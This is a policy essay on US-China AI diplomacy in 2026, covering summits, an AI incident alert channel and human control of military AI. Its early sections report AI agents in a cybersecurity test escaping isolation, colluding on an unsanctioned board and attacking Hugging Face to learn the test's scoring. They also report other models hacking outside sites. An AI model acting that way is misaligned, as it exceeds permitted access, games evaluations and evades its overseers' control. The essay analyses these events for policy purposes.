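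Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, according to Fudan University. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. In Xinhua's short report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo speaks of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but doesn't mention nonstate actors. As before their Geneva meeting, the governments had agreed to talk without saying publicly that they agreed on what to discuss.

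In July, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

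Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked outside sites. Both companies paused training and mostly resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

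In Geneva, Chinese officials had dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern, but that was harder to do after the July attack. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. The agents involved were American. Americans who want talks with China usually ask how to make Chinese laboratories more careful, but the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party probably fears a rushed American model more than anything Chinese companies might build. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to find out what Washington is doing about OpenAI.

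The break-in also made it easier to imagine an accident that looks like an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that a government might retaliate before it knew which it was facing.

The break-in's influence on the officials themselves is harder to judge. In late August, more than a month after it happened, Bessent's agenda still reportedly centred on keeping powerful models from nonstate actors. Three weeks later, he proposed a system of incident alerts. The timing suggests that the break-in helped prompt the proposal, but Chinese experts had been asking for such a system before then. Around the time of the May summit, one expert wanted mechanisms for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, according to a summary in AI Safety in China.

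### Advice before the September talks

Relations over AI got worse during the summer. After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's national database of software vulnerabilities listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude. A report in early September said the planned AI discussion would not happen.

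China set out its terms indirectly, through a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The account published two principles for the talks, which many observers took as a signal from Beijing. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should prove that its rules bind its own companies, for instance by investigating Anthropic and making it submit to outside audits.

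MacCarthy and Schonander had given the most cautious advice in July, proposing regular technical exchanges without negotiations. The exchanges would cover a few subjects: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls and Chinese access to models like Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the two sides could discuss how to make open models more secure, but that the Americans shouldn't press China to stop releasing them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

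This plan deliberately leaves out most of what either government wants from the other. With nothing to trade, the dialogue can't fail because of a bad trade, but it also can't get either government to do something it wasn't already inclined to do. That limitation matters more if the danger is close.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, thought the danger was close enough to ask for much more. Its September report wanted American officials to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. They should then ask outright whether China was open to developing ways to pace AI, the idea in the July letter from AI companies' staff. The report proposed five results:

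- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared, initially narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both sides to slow down
- a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries' researchers should publish their latest work on alignment and control
- a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control

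The second item uses China's own phrase, so Beijing could hardly object to discussing a distinction it had asked for. The fourth is the most open to attack from the competition side. The think tank argues that better control techniques give no country a lasting advantage, and that the United States might gain from publishing them even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could build them into open models that people everywhere download. But RAND's objection that a more controllable model is also more useful to an army still applies.

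The think tank also claims that the United States had already mostly met China's second condition. The administration had taken American models off the market for weeks, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. (California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.) These measures would probably not have satisfied Beijing. Washington's system for approving new models was secret, so American officials couldn't use it to prove much, and most of the other pressure came from the states.

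Xiao, writing from Tsinghua, wanted to organise the talks around a list of shared risks. She took its three headings from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as harm to children and lost jobs. On misuse, she suggested that the governments name kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. On malfunctions, she suggested a technical working group to compare testing methods and incident reporting. She thought systemic risks might be the easiest area in which to show goodwill.

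Xiao wrote with unusual frankness about her own side, saying that Beijing had yet to state a clear agenda in public, which left Americans to propose most of the subjects. But she also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In practice that mostly constrains Washington, and a competition-minded reader would see it as a concession in exchange for talks.

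In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026), a columnist on Asian technology, asked for less than any of the others. She argued that each side needs only enough visibility into the other's fears and precautions to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse to race. She cited figures from Concordia AI that support both hope and doubt about China. Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

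None of these writers works for an institution that was clearly founded to focus on either competition or catastrophe. They disagree mostly about how much time is left and how much Beijing would tolerate.

### New York and Washington

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed the alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not up for negotiation and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

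China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that the meeting was part of a round of trade talks. In 2024 Beijing had left AI to the diplomats who manage relations with Washington, but now both governments gave it to senior economic officials with direct access to their presidents. That probably made agreement quicker. It also put AI alongside the dispute over chip controls, which Xi was pressing to have loosened as one of his main requests that week.

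Trump was discouraging in public. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei asked the Security Council to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then add verification and a global alert system. On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" By then his Treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel.

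Xi's visit ended on 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) sets out that text's wording on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI as item seven.

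| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
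| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this; the ministry writes "AI" |

Unlike their accounts of the Geneva talks, which had little in common, the two governments' 2026 accounts match almost word for word, so officials must have negotiated the wording. The main difference is the dialogue's name, which could mislead readers. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't specifically about the far-beyond-human systems that MIRI wants to ban.

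Officials differed more when they explained the agreement afterwards. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had pointed out that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Wang seemed to be complaining about chip controls, while Kratsios seemed mainly to be reassuring Americans that the talks would not lead to regulation.

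Of the five results the Center for American Progress wanted, the summit produced the red phone, at least on paper, and a month for the next meeting. It produced no definition of a security threat, no promise to publish research and no joint statement on loss of control. MacCarthy and Schonander came closer to predicting the outcome, but they were too pessimistic about a crisis mechanism. The industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested that the dialogue could create one with agreed red lines, and they thought this was too much to hope for in the next phase. Within three months, the governments agreed on the beginnings of the mechanism, though without the red lines.

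### What the incident channel covers

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The American proposal in New York was for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent's description could cover a serious laboratory accident that doesn't threaten national security, while the New York proposal could cover a terrorist attack that used AI but neither country's own models. Neither published text defines an incident. It's also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

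The threshold would determine which incidents the two governments had to report to each other. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. A low threshold would have required Washington to tell Beijing about an embarrassing intrusion into an ally's system, while a high one would have let it withhold a sign that models under test were getting out, a month before the much larger break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether even that attack would have qualified, since neither the attackers nor the target were Chinese.

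The governments have not said who will staff the channel either. The company that built a model will usually know about an accident before any official does, so an alert would have to wait for the company to report to its government. Like Asia Society, Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", and proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about crisis communication. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese power company, somebody would first have to decide whether to report it through the AI channel, the military one or both.

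The hardest question is what should follow an alert. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche pointed to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argued that the United States and China lack a shared understanding of how to respond. If Washington warned Beijing that American AI agents were running uncontrolled in Chinese networks, Chinese engineers would want to know how the agents got in and how to stop them. An honest answer might reveal a software flaw that American spies also use, or what an unreleased model can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the countries might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though this would help with only some incidents.

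A government may also decide not to call, because alerts are embarrassing and it can't be sure the other country will believe it. Delangue has asked what would have happened if Hugging Face had never disclosed the attack. The Center for American Progress admits that earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed record, but still considers them worth having.

This is a good argument for regular meetings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published as the summit ended, argues in its subtitle that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials who have met repeatedly to discuss false alarms are more likely to believe each other about a real one. RAND drew a similar lesson from the history of nuclear locks. The Institute for Security and Technology, which employs Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, is hard to place in either camp because it runs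 one programme to tighten enforcement of chip controls and another to reduce the risks of AI.

### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China had not listed either subject in its public summary.

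Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke writes that Trump, who had rejected new guardrails two months earlier, said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

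If Bessent is right, the understanding is much broader than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be a change of position for China, which declined to sign the American declaration on military AI in 2023. Both governments published the Lima statement, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the 2026 talks contained the agreement. China's phrase about human control is general enough to include military decisions without committing Beijing to anything about them. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell what "major" means, or whether Xi would describe the conversation in the same way.

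It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue round due in November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and no public account seems to confirm that a separate session followed. They may have counted the Shenzhen conversations, which Bessent had said would "advance" the dialogue, as that round. Officials could also have met without announcing it or let the date pass. A missed date would not be a disaster, but the channel has no definitions or staff, so it depends on the governments continuing to meet.

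### The case against talking

Few people who worry mainly about China seem to have opposed the talks outright. Even Chris McGuire said that tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The strongest case against the talks therefore combines different sceptics' objections to parts of them.

The case against the talks begins with distrust of China. Senator Blumenthal expects intellectual property theft, and Dodge and Hochberg expect cheating. If they are right, an agreement would restrain only the United States. Kratsios worries that talks will drift, which is a reason to avoid even harmless meetings. Officials who run a dialogue need something to show for it, and China most wants to discuss American restrictions. The talks also make Beijing more respectable. Roytburg notes that Xi's remarks in Washington let China present itself as the responsible party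 on AI.

A sceptic could go further and object to the incident channel itself. Beijing would learn from an American alert what an American model can do and how it escaped. China might also use an alert as an alibi, with its army attacking an American network and then claiming that a laboratory had lost control of an agent.

The objection about cheating is weak against what the governments have agreed, because a dialogue and a telephone line offer almost nothing to cheat on, though it would be much stronger against a pause. The worry about theft is a reason to choose the subjects carefully, as MacCarthy and Schonander had already recommended. The possible alibi is more troubling. China could make the same excuse without a channel, but the channel could make it more believable if the rules, which are still unsettled, allow an alert by phone call alone. Requiring logs and technical details would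 make a false alert harder to sustain.

### Bessent's two positions

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause." In November he accepted a different restraint, defending the understanding on military decisions. He said that "there's nothing to do with competition" in a rule that a human must be involved before any major military operation.

Taken literally, the first remark means that the United States could pause if China would pause too and Washington could verify it. The Center for American Progress mentions this as the optimistic reading, which would put Bessent in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. If the administration believed this, it would at least ask Beijing about a pause, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

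Bessent's other statements fit a less hopeful reading. He told CNBC that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which attackers already use. Someone who believes that has a reason to continue development even if China offers to stop, since a pause would leave the existing Chinese models in circulation and give others time to catch up. China's refusal would then be a convenient argument against a pause, and US policy would stay the same even if China agreed to one.

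The second remark is true only because the rule is so modest. Neither country gains from a war that nobody ordered. But because speed matters in combat, an army that lets machines choose targets without waiting for a person might beat one that doesn't, so a rule against doing this would greatly affect competition. Bessent limits the rule to "major" operations, which leaves both armies free to automate most of the decisions where speed counts.

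His positions are consistent if he judges each measure by whether it would slow American AI. By that test he can accept talks, an alert channel and, at least as an expectation, an exchange of methods for testing models, which is further than RAND would go. It is less clear whether he would accept joint testing. The Center for American Progress cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, which Washington has not publicly taken up.

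The current US government will accept a limit on how armies use AI if it has to give up little and the limit requires no inspections, but it will not accept a limit on how fast companies develop AI. People who want more from it would probably get further by asking it to agree with China on what each country tests for before releasing a model. Each country could do most of that testing at home, and the United States would not lose its lead by spending a few weeks on it.
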